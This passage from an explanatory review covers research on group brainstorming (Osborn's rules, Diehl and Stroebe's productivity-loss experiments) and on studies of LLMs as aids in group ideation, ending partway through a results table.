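# Generative AI in group idea generation: how it helps groups get unstuck and whether it costs them skills

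## Why do groups get stuck when they look for ideas, and how is success measured?

In group ideation, several people generate, share and choose ideas for one problem. The best-known form is brainstorming, where a group calls out as many ideas as it can and leaves criticism for later. Sessions usually begin with a divergent stage, where people produce many different ideas, and end with a convergent stage, where they compare the ideas, keep a few and develop them. Psychologists have run experiments on such groups since the 1950s. In the past few years, researchers have added large language models (LLMs) to the groups. An LLM is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text and writes replies to prompts. Much of the help people hope to get from LLMs is with weaknesses that psychologists found in groups long before AI.

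### Osborn's rules

Alex Osborn, a partner in the New York advertising agency BBDO, started running group idea sessions at his firm in the late 1930s. Participants called them "brainstorm sessions", using "storm" in the military sense, because Osborn wanted them to attack a problem together like commandos. Challenger's *The Man Who Taught Brains to Storm* reprints the four rules Osborn published in 1948. Nobody criticises an idea until the next day. Wild ideas are welcome, because toning an idea down is easier than thinking one up. The group aims for quantity, since a longer list should contain more good ideas. Members also combine and improve each other's ideas.

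Osborn recommended giving a narrow problem to a group of five to ten people, senior and junior together. He cited a session in which ten people produced 87 ideas for the opening of a drugstore in 90 minutes, and he admitted that many of them were useless. He also claimed that the average person could think up twice as many ideas in a group as alone, and this claim attracted psychologists' interest. His advice that people also work alone before and after the group session got less attention. *Creative reflections on brainstorming* (Byron, 2012) quotes his 1963 complaint that people had seized on the method as a panacea and mistaken it for a complete way of solving problems.

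### Groups against the same people working alone

Four people will nearly always list more ideas than one person, so a fair test of Osborn's claim compares a group of four with four people who work alone. Researchers call the four who work alone a nominal group, meaning a group in name only, and pool their lists, counting any repeated idea once. If talking together neither helped nor hurt, the real and nominal groups would score the same.

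People who brainstorm in a group usually produce fewer ideas than a "nominal group", which is the same number of people working alone with their ideas pooled afterward. Taylor, Berry and Block ran the first test at Yale in 1958, with 12-minute sessions, and their nominal groups produced nearly twice as many different ideas as their real ones. Diehl and Stroebe (1987), in *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups*, counted 22 such experiments. Nominal groups produced more ideas in 18 of them, and the other four, which all used groups of two, found no difference. The result was not limited to students. The 18 include *The effect of group participation on brainstorming effectiveness for 2 industrial samples* (Dunnette, Campbell and Jaastad, 1963), in which 48 research scientists and 48 advertising staff at the manufacturer 3M each tackled some problems alone and others in a group of four.

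### What holds a group back

Suppose four librarians, Rosa, Tom, Imran and Lena, meet to think of ways to attract more teenagers to their library. Several things can go wrong.

Tom describes a gaming evening at such length that Rosa forgets her idea about homework help. This is production blocking, in which people lose ideas because they have to wait, listen or attend to others. Imran thinks of letting teenagers sleep over among the shelves but keeps quiet because he expects the others to laugh. This is evaluation apprehension, in which people hold back ideas for fear of being judged. Lena notices that her colleagues are doing fine without her and stops trying, which psychologists call social loafing or free riding.

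Diehl and Stroebe tested which of these made groups less productive in four experiments with pupils and students in Tübingen, Germany. In the first, 48 boys aged 15 to 17 had 15 minutes to suggest ways of improving relations between Germans and foreign "guest workers". Half worked in groups of four and half worked alone. To test for loafing, the researchers told some boys that they would assess each person's output and others that they would assess only the pooled output. Personal assessment raised the number of different ideas from about 24 to 32 in real groups and from about 65 to 84 in nominal groups. But the instruction explained only about 8% of the variation in the scores, while working together or apart explained 83%.

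The second experiment tested the effect of fear of judgement. Thirty-six psychology students brainstormed alone, and the researchers told some of them that judges were listening behind a one-way mirror, or that other students would watch a film of the session in class. Students who expected no audience averaged about 47 ideas per topic, and those who expected either kind of audience averaged about 26. Fear of judgement therefore reduced the number of ideas, but it did not explain why groups produced fewer. When Diehl and Stroebe made the same threat to real and nominal groups in a third experiment, with 64 students, the gap between the two stayed wide.

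In Diehl and Stroebe's fourth experiment, sixty psychology students looked for ways to reduce unemployment. Some sat in separate rooms with a panel of lights that showed when a fellow "group member" was talking, so that the researchers could impose a group's turn-taking on people who were physically alone.

| Condition (four people each) | Different ideas |
|---|---|
| Real group around a table | 56 |
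| Separate rooms, wait for the lights, hear the others | 38 |
| Separate rooms, wait for the lights, hear nobody | 46 |
| Separate rooms, ignore the lights | 103 |
| Working alone, no lights | 106 |

Having to wait to speak cut output by more than half, whether or not people could hear each other. Lack of time was not the reason, since the real groups talked for only 73% of their session. Diehl and Stroebe suspected that people can hold only a few ideas in short-term memory and therefore cannot think of new ones while waiting to speak.

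This experiment, like the first, had only three groups in each condition. The gap between 46 and 103 is large enough to be credible anyway, but the smaller differences may not be, and Diehl and Stroebe acknowledged that their third experiment might have been too small to detect an effect of apprehension. Others have disagreed about the cause. Mullen, Johnson and Salas (1991), in *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups*, combined the earlier studies statistically and confirmed that real groups do worse in both quantity and quality. They found the largest losses in big groups, with an experimenter in the room, and when people spoke their ideas instead of writing them. Byron reports that they took this pattern as a sign that social pressure matters more than turn-taking. Yet in *The Effects of Evaluation and Production Blocking* (1992), an experiment with 171 psychology students in groups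 of three, blocking reduced the number of ideas and outside evaluation had no significant effect. On balance, the evidence favours blocking as the main cause, with apprehension and loafing as smaller ones.

Two more obstacles are cognitive rather than social. After Tom suggests a gaming evening, the librarians propose a film evening, a quiz evening and a music evening. This is fixation, staying close to ideas already seen instead of searching further. *Stuck on your ideas* (Fradera, 2011) describes it as a mental narrowing that sets in when people hear what others suggest. After about twenty minutes, the group reaches idea saturation, the point at which it stops finding new ideas.

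A group may also believe it has run out of ideas when it hasn't. Byron, who has run many brainstorming workshops, noticed that groups list the obvious ideas first, then slow down sharply, and that the more unusual ideas come after the slowdown, when most people are restless and want to stop. That is one facilitator's observation, but experiments point the same way. In *The creative cliff illusion*, Lucas and Nordgren (2020) compared people's expectations with their actual performance in eight studies. People expected their creativity to fall as a session went on, but it held steady or improved. People who held this belief more strongly also came up with fewer creative ideas, according to *Keep Brainstorming*, Kellogg Insight's summary of the research. People probably mistake a slower flow of ideas, or a growing sense of effort, for worse ideas, as *Metacognitive Prediction of Creative Performance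 in Divergent Thinking* suggests. A group that feels out of ideas may therefore have some of its best ones still to come, which makes it harder to tell when it needs help.

### Writing instead of talking

If waiting is the problem, groups can let everyone produce ideas at once. In brainwriting, people first write down their ideas silently and in parallel, each on their own page, then read each other's and add more, alone or in discussion. Shaer, Cooper and colleagues (2024), who added an LLM to the procedure in *AI-Augmented Brainwriting*, note that brainwriting often yields more ideas than a face-to-face session. La Scala, Berney and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Joins the Brainstorm*, cite earlier studies in which brainwriting also improved quality and originality, and others in which people who alternated between working alone and in a group produced more good ideas.

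Electronic brainstorming does the same on networked computers. Members type whenever they like and see each other's ideas on the screen, often without names, so they should spend less time waiting and worry less about being judged. Researchers long disputed whether it made groups better than their members working alone, as shown by the titles "Computer brainstorms: More heads are better than one" (1993) and, later, "Electronic Brainstorming: The Illusion of Productivity".

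Stroebe and Diehl reviewed the remedies tried up to then and concluded that even the most successful had only raised groups to the level their members would have reached working alone. They thought an "illusion of group effectivity" kept the talking session popular anyway. Later work was more hopeful. *Beyond productivity loss in brainstorming groups* (2010), which surveys three decades of this research, reports that other people's ideas can stimulate one's own once blocking is removed. The older finding still sets a demanding standard for studies of AI, because a group with an LLM may beat a talking group without one and do no better than the same people writing down ideas alone.

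### How researchers score ideas

The simplest measure is fluency, the number of ideas a person or group produces in a given time. Researchers usually clean the list before counting. La Scala and colleagues, for instance, removed comments such as "I agree" and any idea that a rater found irrelevant to the problem.

Originality is how unusual a single idea is. One way to score it is by rarity. In *Improving the Creativity of Organizational Work Groups*, Thompson (2003) asked executives to list uses for a cardboard box and gave a point for any use that fewer than 5% of the class had thought of. Raters or a computer program can also score originality.

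Idea diversity is how different the ideas in a set are from one another. In Thompson's example, a person who would use the box as a home for a hamster, a turtle and a dog has three ideas in one category, while someone who would worship it, make a telephone of it and trade it as currency has three ideas in three categories. For larger sets, researchers now often use software that turns each idea into a list of numbers representing its meaning and then measures how far apart the ideas are. Ideas can be original without being diverse. For example, ten strange variations on a library sleepover might each score as original and still make a narrow set.

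To measure the quality of ideas, researchers have people rate them against set criteria. Shaer and colleagues had three experts and six novices rate ideas from 1 to 5 on relevance to the problem, innovation and insightfulness, meaning how deep an understanding of the problem the idea reflects. Before averaging such scores, researchers check whether the raters agree. A common statistic is Kendall's W, which is 0 when the raters' rankings show no agreement and 1 when the rankings are identical. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, used five raters and report values between 0.69 and 0.85, which is substantial agreement. Diehl and Stroebe used a looser check, counting two raters as agreeing if their marks on a five-point scale were within one point of each other, and found about 95% agreement. Two people marking at random,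 with every mark equally likely, would agree 52% of the time under that rule.

Even with reliable scores, researchers must decide what to add up. Suppose three groups of librarians work on the teenager problem and judges rate each idea from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent).

| Group | Ratings | Number of ideas | Average rating | Best idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3, 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, 2 | **8** | 2.5 | 3 |
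| B | 4, 4, 4, 3 | 4 | **3.75** | 4 |
| C | 5, 2, 2, 2, 1 | 5 | 2.4 | **5** |

Group A has the most ideas, B the highest average quality and C the best single idea. A also has the highest total rating (20, against 15 for B and 12 for C), because each extra idea adds to the total. If the library can afford to try only one idea, C has done best, and its four weak ideas do no harm. Shaer and colleagues cite an argument from innovation research that one great idea is worth more than many average ones. This holds only if the group recognises the great idea when choosing. *Beyond productivity loss in brainstorming groups* gives reason to doubt that it will, since people choosing among their own ideas tend to prefer feasible ones to original ones.

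The choice of measure has changed the conclusions of experiments. In Diehl and Stroebe's first experiment, the average idea was about as original and feasible in real groups as in nominal ones. But nominal groups had 9.5 good ideas and real groups had 2.5, where a good idea was one with the top mark on one scale and at least the second-best on the other. *Too Late to Prune* (2026) studied when teams should get access to an AI assistant. Some teams got it only after they had compared their ideas and kept a few. These teams submitted 73% more proposals than teams without AI, but judges did not rate their work as more creative. If each proposal earns a bonus of only 0.1 points to reward breadth, the late-access teams come out ahead.

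To compare results across studies with different scales, researchers use an effect size, written *d* or, with a correction for small samples, *g*. It is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread. If groups with an AI average 12 ideas, groups without one average 10, and the standard deviation is 4, then *d* is 0.5. By convention, about 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen group from the better condition outscores one from the other about 56% of the time when *d* is 0.2 and about 71% of the time when *d* is 0.8.

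These measures all describe what a session produces. To learn how the session affects participants, researchers have to test them alone, without the AI. A change that appears soon after the session is a carry-over effect, and it may fade. Loss of skill means a lasting decline, which only later tests can establish.

### Ways of bringing an AI into the group

Group members may share one AI tool, prompting it together and all seeing its answers. In Shaer and colleagues' sessions, students around one table first wrote their own ideas on an online whiteboard, then jointly prompted GPT-3, an early LLM from OpenAI, and pasted its output onto the board.

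Alternatively, each member has a private assistant and may or may not share the results with the group. This is probably the easiest arrangement to fall into because it needs no setup. It hides part of the thinking from the others, and *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) leaves open whether shared documents are enough to keep a team judging ideas together when members use AI in separate chats.

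A third arrangement makes the AI a "peer" that posts ideas like any other member. La Scala and colleagues built one using OpenAI's GPT-4o. When their student groups shared ideas live, it added one idea to the board, labeled as the AI's, for every three from the humans. The AI can also act as a facilitator, which sorts ideas and prompts the group instead of contributing ideas. Govers and colleagues gave teams a tool, running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, that grouped the sticky notes on an online whiteboard by meaning. The tool could also act as an expert, refining ideas already on the board or finding relevant real incidents.

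Designs also differ in whether the AI peer contributes on a timer or waits until someone asks. The tool from Govers and colleagues contributed every five to seven minutes in an early version and only on request in the final one. When they searched the earlier literature, they found AI peers almost only in the stage of generating ideas and none in the later stages. *A Review of LLM-Assisted Ideation* (Li, Padilla and colleagues, 2025) examined 61 studies, of which only nine dealt with ideation in groups.

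## Does AI help a group that has run out of ideas?

An LLM can always suggest more ideas, so a stalled group that asks for them will see its list grow again. It is harder to establish whether the members start having ideas of their own again. People in these studies often say that the AI got them thinking, but the measured effect is mostly longer lists.

### How a suggestion could free a group or trap it

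Imagine that the four librarians have spent twenty minutes discussing gaming, film, quiz and music evenings and can't think of anything else. Lena asks an LLM, which suggests paying teenagers to teach older visitors how to use their phones.

The AI's suggestion is a new cue, and cues remind people of things they know but hadn't connected with the problem. Rosa remembers that the local school requires volunteer hours, and Tom thinks of Saturday jobs. The suggestion also gives the group something to react to, even if it isn't good. When Tom explains why the library could never afford to pay anyone, somebody may think of what it could offer instead.

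Nobody in the room came up with the LLM's idea, so Imran can criticise it without offending a colleague. He can also try out his sleepover idea on the LLM before he risks sharing it with the others. Three of the eight students interviewed for *LADICA* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) said that fear of judgement kept them from sharing ideas in face-to-face teamwork. *Fostering Innovation with Generative AI* (La Scala, Bartłomiejczyk and colleagues, 2025) tried to reduce this fear with an AI editor that makes people's contributions more anonymous. In a randomised experiment with groups, the editor did strengthen anonymity.

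Finally, the LLM can fill gaps when time is short. With five minutes left, the librarians can ask it what they have missed and copy its answer.

The same help can also cause fixation. Suppose the LLM receives the librarians' list and suggests a karaoke evening, and they carry on listing evenings. *Brainstorming with a Generative Language Model* (2025) reviews earlier experiments, which found that people who see typical or closely related ideas tend to produce less novel but more useful ideas themselves, and that seeing more ideas increases fixation. The effect of the LLM's help therefore depends a lot on what the group asks it to do. Govers and colleagues built a tool with one button that generated an idea related to the notes the team had selected. Another button sent the whole board to the model and asked for a three-to-five-word hint about something the team hadn't considered. In the library,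 the related-idea button would probably produce the karaoke evening, while the hint button might produce "getting home safely".

### What people say about getting unstuck

In an early study, *Collaborative Canvas*, Gonzalez, Silva Moran and colleagues (2024) at IBM built a shared whiteboard on which people could ask Llama 2, a model Meta released in 2023, for a batch of sticky notes. Eight IBM designers who run idea workshops tried it in hour-long sessions, in groups of two or three. They thought it could supply ideas at the start of a workshop and get groups "unstuck" when ideas dried up. Most preferred to generate notes on a private scratchpad and check them before showing the others.

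The designers were predicting how the tool would work in their own workshops. The researchers did not wait for a group to stall before bringing in the AI, and no group worked without it. The practice task was to list the benefits of using LLMs in design workshops, so it did little to encourage doubts.

The IBM team also tried the canvas with 17 professionals who had experience of online idea workshops. They valued the AI's help with running a session and the perspectives and ideas it could add. But they feared losing human perspectives and critical thinking, and that harmful output could damage their reputation. They asked for private space and a clear record of which person or AI had contributed each idea. Their experience makes these fears about the future worth attention, but the study did not establish that anyone's thinking had suffered.

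*Breaking Barriers or Building Dependency?* (Zhang, Sun and An, 2025) describes actual deadlocks in a classroom. The study followed 22 students on a design history course in Shenzhen, China, through three debates over four weeks. Each team of five had ten minutes to prepare and one laptop with ChatGPT 3.5, now an old model. The researchers recorded the debates and afterwards interviewed every student for about half an hour. Debating teams look for arguments rather than inventions, but they can run out of ideas in the same way.

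One student said that when nobody had a specific idea at the start of a discussion, ChatGPT produced a lot of text. Not all of it was usable, the student said, but "After seeing AI's response, our minds start working". Another said that ChatGPT filled awkward silences with absurd reasons, which people discussed until they had ideas of their own. This fits the view that a bad suggestion can still be useful. Students also felt free to ask ChatGPT questions they would have been embarrassed to ask a person.

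The same students described a growing dependency on ChatGPT. One said that it gave so many answers at once that "our team skips the thinking phase". Another, who credited it with clearing the team's mental blocks, complained that the team now focused more on its output than on what their opponents were saying. A third noticed fixation in teams that ChatGPT had helped to get started: once a team had built on its framework, members felt that their theory was complete and resisted new ideas. But one student said that their team trusted and used ChatGPT less after it made mistakes.

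All of this comes from interviews. The logs record 59 messages to ChatGPT across the three debates, about ten per team per debate, but not how long a deadlock lasted or what ended it. No team debated without AI, so some of those silences might have ended without it. "Dependency" here means over-reliance during the debates. The researchers didn't test how well the students debated without AI, so the study can't show whether they lost skill.

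### Workshops with and without AI

Govers and colleagues did compare teams that had AI with teams that didn't. Their participants imagined they worked for a company developing an AI product. They listed the product's possible benefits and risks, grouped them, and proposed ways to reduce each risk.

The researchers first designed the tool with its likely users, in five workshops with 28 people in Britain in the summer of 2025. In two workshops, participants worked without AI and were then asked what help they would have wanted. In the other three, they tried a first version, built on GPT-4.1, that posted ideas unprompted. Participants found this intrusive, and one called it "patronising". They wanted the AI to wait for an invitation and, at least early on, to give hints instead of complete ideas. Some already found it useful during a lull, and one said that it "allowed us to get a new idea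 when we were somewhat stuck".

The researchers rebuilt the tool to respond only when asked, either with hints or with complete ideas of about ten words.

They then ran ten workshops with 54 new participants, in teams of four to seven. Most teams used one of two structured methods:

- In a Futures Wheel, the team writes a trend in the middle of the board, such as "chatbot companions become mainstream", and asks what would happen next. It adds each consequence that everyone finds plausible, then asks the same question about those consequences, until there are three rings.
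- In Empathy Mapping, the team picks two people whom the product would affect, one easy to relate to and one not. It then writes down what each of them would see, say, do, hear, think and feel.

Both methods help prevent stalling even without AI, because the team always has a next question to answer. Any benefit from the AI therefore had to come on top of that support.

Six teams assessed a chatbot companion that offers emotional support. Three had the AI and three didn't, and in each set of three, one team used a Futures Wheel, one used Empathy Mapping and one had a blank board. Four more teams assessed a system that monitors kidney patients and allocates transplants. They used only the Futures Wheel and Empathy Mapping, with one AI team and one unaided team for each method.

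Outside raters then judged every item. The table shows some of the results, with the higher rating in bold where the difference was statistically significant.

| | Chatbot, with AI | Chatbot, no AI | Kidneys, with AI | Kidneys, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits, risks and mitigations listed | 242 | 163 | 138 | 98 |
| Plausibility of risks (1–5) | **3.86** | 3.56 | 3.70 | 3.65 |
| Uniqueness of risks to this product (1–3) | 1.89 | 1.87 | **1.96** | 1.75 |
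| Novelty of risks (1–3) | 1.83 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.70 |
| Effectiveness of mitigations (1–5) | **3.67** | 3.40 | **3.85** | 3.68 |
| Participants' confidence in assessing risks (1–5) | **3.80** | 3.03 | 1.77 | 2.00 |

For the chatbot, the AI teams listed 48% more items, and raters gave them higher marks on six of eight measures of quality, all except uniqueness and novelty. The AI teams also said they would feel more confident, less anxious and more in control if they were responsible for the chatbot. Because the questions were about that responsibility, the lower anxiety doesn't show that team members were less afraid of each other's judgement.

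For the kidney system, the AI teams' work was better in only a few respects. Raters found their risks more specific to the product and their mitigations slightly more effective, but the benefits they listed less specific to it. Participants felt no more confident. Govers and colleagues write that the AI teams listed 22% more items for this system, but the counts in their results, 138 against 98, give an increase of 41%.

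They suggest that AI helps most when people know enough to build on its suggestions, and far more people know what a companion chatbot is like than how hospitals allocate kidneys. That is plausible, but the raters may also explain the weaker result, since they worked in law or AI engineering and may have found it hard to recognise a good idea about transplants.

In the workshops, teams mostly turned to the AI when they had run out of ideas or were running out of time. One participant said that it helped "whenever we as a group got stuck", and another that nobody wanted to use it until the team had come up with its own ideas. The kidney teams had particular trouble with running out of ideas. The AI's biggest effect on their lists was on mitigations, which teams wrote last. They listed 59 with AI and 29 without. We would expect the biggest effect there if teams used the AI to fill gaps near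 the end. But one participant noticed that people became "less critical of what the tool said" under time pressure.

Fewer than a quarter of the AI teams' 380 ideas came directly from the AI, so people wrote at least 285 of them. The teams without AI wrote 261. The AI teams had 29 members and the others had 25, so people wrote about ten ideas each either way. The AI seems to have added to what people produced without replacing it, though some of the ideas people wrote may have started as AI hints. The risks the AI suggested were mostly failures of the model itself, while those people wrote were more about society and the long term.

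### How much can ten workshops show?

These comparisons are too small to be strong evidence. Team members talk to each other, so their ideas aren't independent, and the sample size is effectively the number of teams. The chatbot comparison has three teams on each side and the kidney comparison has two. If AI made no difference, the three AI teams would still take the top three places in the chatbot comparison by chance one time in 20, and the two AI teams would take the top two places in the kidney comparison one time in six.

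The reported significance tests don't solve this problem. Govers and colleagues analysed hundreds of ratings with a statistical model that accounts for the brainstorming method and the presence of AI, but not for the team. One unusually good team can therefore make a difference look more certain than it is. The chatbot result is more believable because it shows gains on most measures. The small differences for the kidney system could easily be due to who happened to sign up.

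The finding that teams used the AI mostly when stuck is based on observation, recordings and written comments, not a timed record of requests. It is probably right, since many teams behaved the same way, but it shows only when teams chose to use the AI, not whether it works best then. Testing that would require giving some teams the AI early and others only when they stalled.

### Do people's own ideas start flowing again?

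The most careful measurement of this comes from people working alone. In *Brainstorming with a Generative Language Model*, 75 students at a European university, nearly all in informatics, had ten minutes to think of ways to reduce food waste. Thirty-seven had an app with one button that fetched three ideas from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and another that copied an idea into their own list. They had to request ideas at least once. The other 38 had no AI.

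The typical student without AI wrote five ideas, while the typical student with AI wrote four but had seven on the list after copying some of the AI's. The AI users' lists also covered five categories of solution instead of three. Students then picked their best four ideas, and judges who didn't know who had used AI rated the AI users' choices higher for novelty (3.4 against 2.9 out of 7) and usefulness. When the researchers left out the ideas that came from the AI, the AI users' own ideas were no more varied, novel or useful than those of students without AI.

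Several students nevertheless said that the AI had inspired them or got them unstuck. When the researchers checked the students' lists, they found that those who felt more stimulated had not written more or better ideas of their own, though their complete lists, including the copied ideas, were longer and more varied. The students may have counted the AI's ideas as partly theirs.

Some students admitted that they wrote fewer ideas out of laziness, and one said there seemed no need to make an effort when the AI was available. The time they spent reading may also explain it. The students asked for ideas between five and six times on average, so they had about 17 AI ideas to read and judge in ten minutes. Overall they reported about as much mental effort as those working alone, which suggests that they moved their effort from writing to choosing. Students who asked more often wrote less, but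 the cause could run either way, since someone who has run out of ideas has more reason to ask.

A few comments sound like fixation. One student felt that the AI was "governing" their thoughts, and another that it drew their attention to its suggestions. But the ideas that students with AI came up with themselves covered about as many categories as the ideas of students without AI, so the experiment did not detect fixation in what they wrote.

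The experiment was too small to be conclusive. It could reliably detect only differences of about two-thirds of a standard deviation, and the drop in students' own ideas was slightly smaller (*d* = 0.58). Students could also use the AI from the first minute, whether or not they were stuck. In the workshops, where teams mostly tried their own ideas first, people wrote about as much with the AI as without it. Asking the AI later may therefore reduce people's own contributions less, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

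Evidence from groups also suggests that an AI can keep a list of ideas growing without getting people to produce more. In *Group Brainstorming with an AI Agent*, Muller, Houde and colleagues had 18 IBM employees brainstorm by text in groups of three, with an agent based on Llama 2 in two of their three sessions. In one session traced in detail, only the AI was still suggesting new ideas in the second half, while the people reacted to earlier ideas and refined them. This may not be a failure, since a group has to stop collecting ideas at some point, and two of the group's final three ideas began with the AI. Across all the sessions with AI, though, nobody took up 84 of its 124 ideas, even to object. *Fostering Innovation with Generative AI* found in a randomised experiment that the AI collaborator was more innovative than the people but did not make them significantly more innovative.

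### Hints or finished ideas?

Govers and colleagues advise that AI should offer hints, not solutions, while a team is still producing ideas. This is sound advice because the librarians can copy a solution like "free bus passes for teenagers on Friday nights" straight onto their list, but if they get only the hint "getting home safely", they have to work out an idea from what they know about the town and may think of others as they do. Participants also preferred hints because they didn't want the AI to think for them. One complained that AI ideas give people the right answer and so teach them "not to think".

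The food-waste experiment offers some indirect support. Before LLMs, idea-support software usually gave people single words or short phrases. Based on studies of those tools, the researchers expected students with AI to write more, but the students wrote less when they got complete ideas they could copy. *Brainstorming with a Generative Language Model* therefore recommends trying partial suggestions that people would have to finish themselves.

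But none of these studies directly compared hints with complete ideas. The final tool in the workshops offered both, so we can't tell which helped. The advice rests mainly on what people asked for in the design workshops, and people don't always know what will make them productive, as with the students who felt inspired. A proper test would give some stalled groups a suggestion in a few words and others the same suggestion in full, then count the new ideas that members write in the next ten minutes.

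The advice should not apply to a whole session either, because a team with five minutes left may have no time to develop a hint. Govers and colleagues accept this, and suggest that in the last stage, when teams decide what to do, the AI can propose concrete solutions and "wild card" ideas to restart discussion.

### Who should start the exchange?

The case for letting people ask first is stronger, though not because of the workshops alone. Govers and colleagues conclude that AI that responds to requests outperforms AI that volunteers ideas, citing complaints about their first version and lower anxiety in teams that used the final one. But those teams were compared with teams that had no AI, and none of the ten workshops included a tool that interrupted. The first version also wrote longer notes, of up to 25 words, and participants complained that discussion stopped while they read them. Shorter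 interruptions might have bothered them less.

An experiment that predates LLMs provides better support. Siangliulue and colleagues (2015), as summarised in *Brainstorming with a Generative Language Model*, gave people example ideas either on request or automatically. Examples helped most when people asked for them, which they mostly did when they had run out of ideas. This direct comparison is consistent with the workshop participants' complaints, and it gives some reason to think that people choose a good moment to ask.

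To ask the AI for help at the right time, however, a group has to know that it is stuck, and Lucas and Nordgren's work on the creative cliff illusion suggests that people judge this poorly. If a group asks at the first silence, it may cut short the slow period in which its more unusual ideas would have come. A fixated group may not ask at all, because it is still producing ideas, such as a sixth kind of evening event, and this feels like progress.

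For this reason, Govers and colleagues would allow the AI to contribute unprompted when a team falls silent for a long time, runs out of ideas or becomes fixated. No version of their tool could recognise these situations, so this is a proposal for future tools. Gonzalez and colleagues raise a less intrusive possibility, in which the AI signals that it has a contribution and the group decides whether to look at it.

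Until someone builds and tests such a tool, a group can get part of the benefit by agreeing beforehand when to ask an LLM for help. The librarians could keep going for five minutes after the first lull, then ask it what kinds of ideas are missing, while they still have time to develop the answer and question it.

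## Do groups that use AI produce more or better ideas?

Groups that ask an LLM for ideas nearly always end up with a longer list. It is harder to tell whether they did better, partly because some researchers count every idea on the list and others count only the ideas that people wrote. Most researchers also report the quality of the average idea, not the best one. Some experiments seem to disagree only because they measured different things.

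### How a longer list can produce a better idea

In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) treat the quality of each new idea as a random draw. The best idea then improves if the group generates more ideas, if the ideas are better on average, or if their quality varies more.

If quality follows a bell curve, the best of ten ideas will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations better than the typical idea, and the best of twenty about 1.9. Doubling the number of ideas therefore improves the best one about as much as making every idea a third of a standard deviation better, or keeping ten ideas but making their quality vary by a fifth more. This assumes that the ideas are independent. If the LLM adds ten variations on the karaoke evening, the librarians gain much less than they would from ten independent ideas.

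Terwiesch and colleagues also compared ideas from GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, with ideas from students in a product design course. Both had to invent products for college students that would cost less than $50, and potential customers rated how likely they would be to buy each one. GPT-4's ideas scored higher on average and were seven times as likely to be among the top 10%. They were also more alike, and customers found them slightly less novel. The experiment shows that an LLM can supply strong ideas, but it didn't test how groups use them, because nobody worked in a group with the AI.

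### Brainwriting with GPT-3

One of the first attempts to find out was the AI-augmented brainwriting session that Shaer and colleagues ran in February 2023. Sixteen students on an interaction design course at Wellesley College, a women's college in the United States, worked in five teams of three or four. They had 70 minutes to find ideas for a device that would help people who work or study on the move, and that people would control by handling a physical object instead of a screen. The session had four steps:

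1. **Silent writing.** Each student had three minutes to write at least three ideas alone, and the team repeated this until everyone had at least six.
2. **Passing on.** The shared online whiteboard took the place of passing sheets of paper around. Team members read and discussed everyone's notes.
3. **Prompting the model.** Some teams first sent GPT-3 a broad request for new kinds of device, and others a specific problem, such as how to keep a portable desk steady on a bus. They then asked how people would use a device or what features it could have.
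4. **Selection.** The team discussed the ideas, moved the best to a separate area and developed them with GPT-3's help. Students also rated the ideas, and each team later picked one for its project.

| Team | Written by people | Written by GPT-3 | Developed together | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 4 | 2 | 26 |
| 2 | 18 | 11 | 11 | 40 |
| 3 | 17 | 2 | 0 | 19 |
| 4 | 24 | 6 | 6 | 36 |
| 5 | 18 | 6 | 3 | 27 |
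| All | 97 | 29 | 22 | 148 |

GPT-3 therefore helped make the lists about 50% longer. We can learn little about its effect on people's own ideas from how many they wrote, because the sixteen students each had to write six, or 96 in total, and they wrote 97. They also wrote most or all of these before using the model, so it had little chance to discourage or inspire them.

All five projects drew on GPT-3. Three teams merged one of their own ideas with one of the model's, and a fourth merged several of each. The fifth team's choice, a pillow that tracks its user's posture, came from GPT-3 alone. GPT-3 wrote only a fifth of the ideas, but the procedure required teams to develop their choices with it, so some mixing was almost guaranteed. No team worked without AI, so it's unclear how good the projects would have been without it. The students' own ratings don't resolve this, since 60% of them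 were the top mark.

Half of the sixteen students said GPT-3 gave them a new or wider view of the problem, while five called it repetitive or uncreative. The model is now very old, so that complaint may not apply to its successors.

### Can a model pick out the good ideas?

A longer list of ideas takes more work to sort, so Shaer and colleagues also tested whether an LLM could help. After the course, they had GPT-4 score all 148 ideas on the same three scales that their expert and novice raters had used. Those raters didn't know who or what had written each idea. GPT-4 scored every idea 29 times, starting afresh each time.

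| Average score (1–5) | Relevance | Innovation | Insightfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.57 | 2.79 | 3.01 |
| Novices | 3.38 | 3.11 | 3.13 |
| GPT-4 | 4.19 | 3.72 | 3.68 |

GPT-4 gave ideas higher scores than people did, but this wouldn't matter to a team that only wanted to rank its ideas. The correlation between GPT-4's ranking and the experts' was 0.56, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none. The correlation between the novices, who were design students, and the experts was 0.60. GPT-4 was therefore nearly as good a guide to expert opinion as the students were, although the experts often disagreed with each other too.

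GPT-4 matched the experts' rankings better at the bottom of the list than at the top. Of the four ideas the experts ranked lowest, GPT-4 placed three in its bottom six. Of the four they ranked highest, it placed one second and the others in the top half. Its largest disagreement over a chosen project was about a sleep mask that changes temperature during a journey and wakes the traveller before their stop. GPT-4 gave the mask 4.9 for innovation, and the experts gave it 2.0.

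Shaer and colleagues suggest that teams could safely discard ideas that GPT-4 scores low, since no team had chosen one, but five chosen ideas are weak evidence for this. The rankings support using a model to flag weak ideas for a second look, but a team shouldn't let it choose the winner, because a mistake at the top of the list does the most harm.

### Longer lists, but fewer ideas from people

Kamada, Manakitrungrueng and Yuizono (2025) compared groups with and without AI in *Simply Incorporating Generative AI into Groups Is Not Enough*. They recruited 24 people from their university in Japan, with an average age of about 25, and put them in groups of three. The groups chatted anonymously on Slack, a workplace chat program, and had 15 minutes to think of ways to increase the sales of a café or a cinema. In one round they worked without AI. In another, they could ask for help from an assistant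 running on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, which replied to each request with three ideas that the whole group could see.

| Average, with 8 groups in each condition | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas people wrote, per group | **17.4** | 8.1 |
| Originality of those ideas (1–7) | 3.31 | 3.18 |
| Elaboration, or amount of concrete detail (1–7) | 3.79 | 3.91 |
| Appropriateness to the problem (1–7) | 5.40 | 5.32 |
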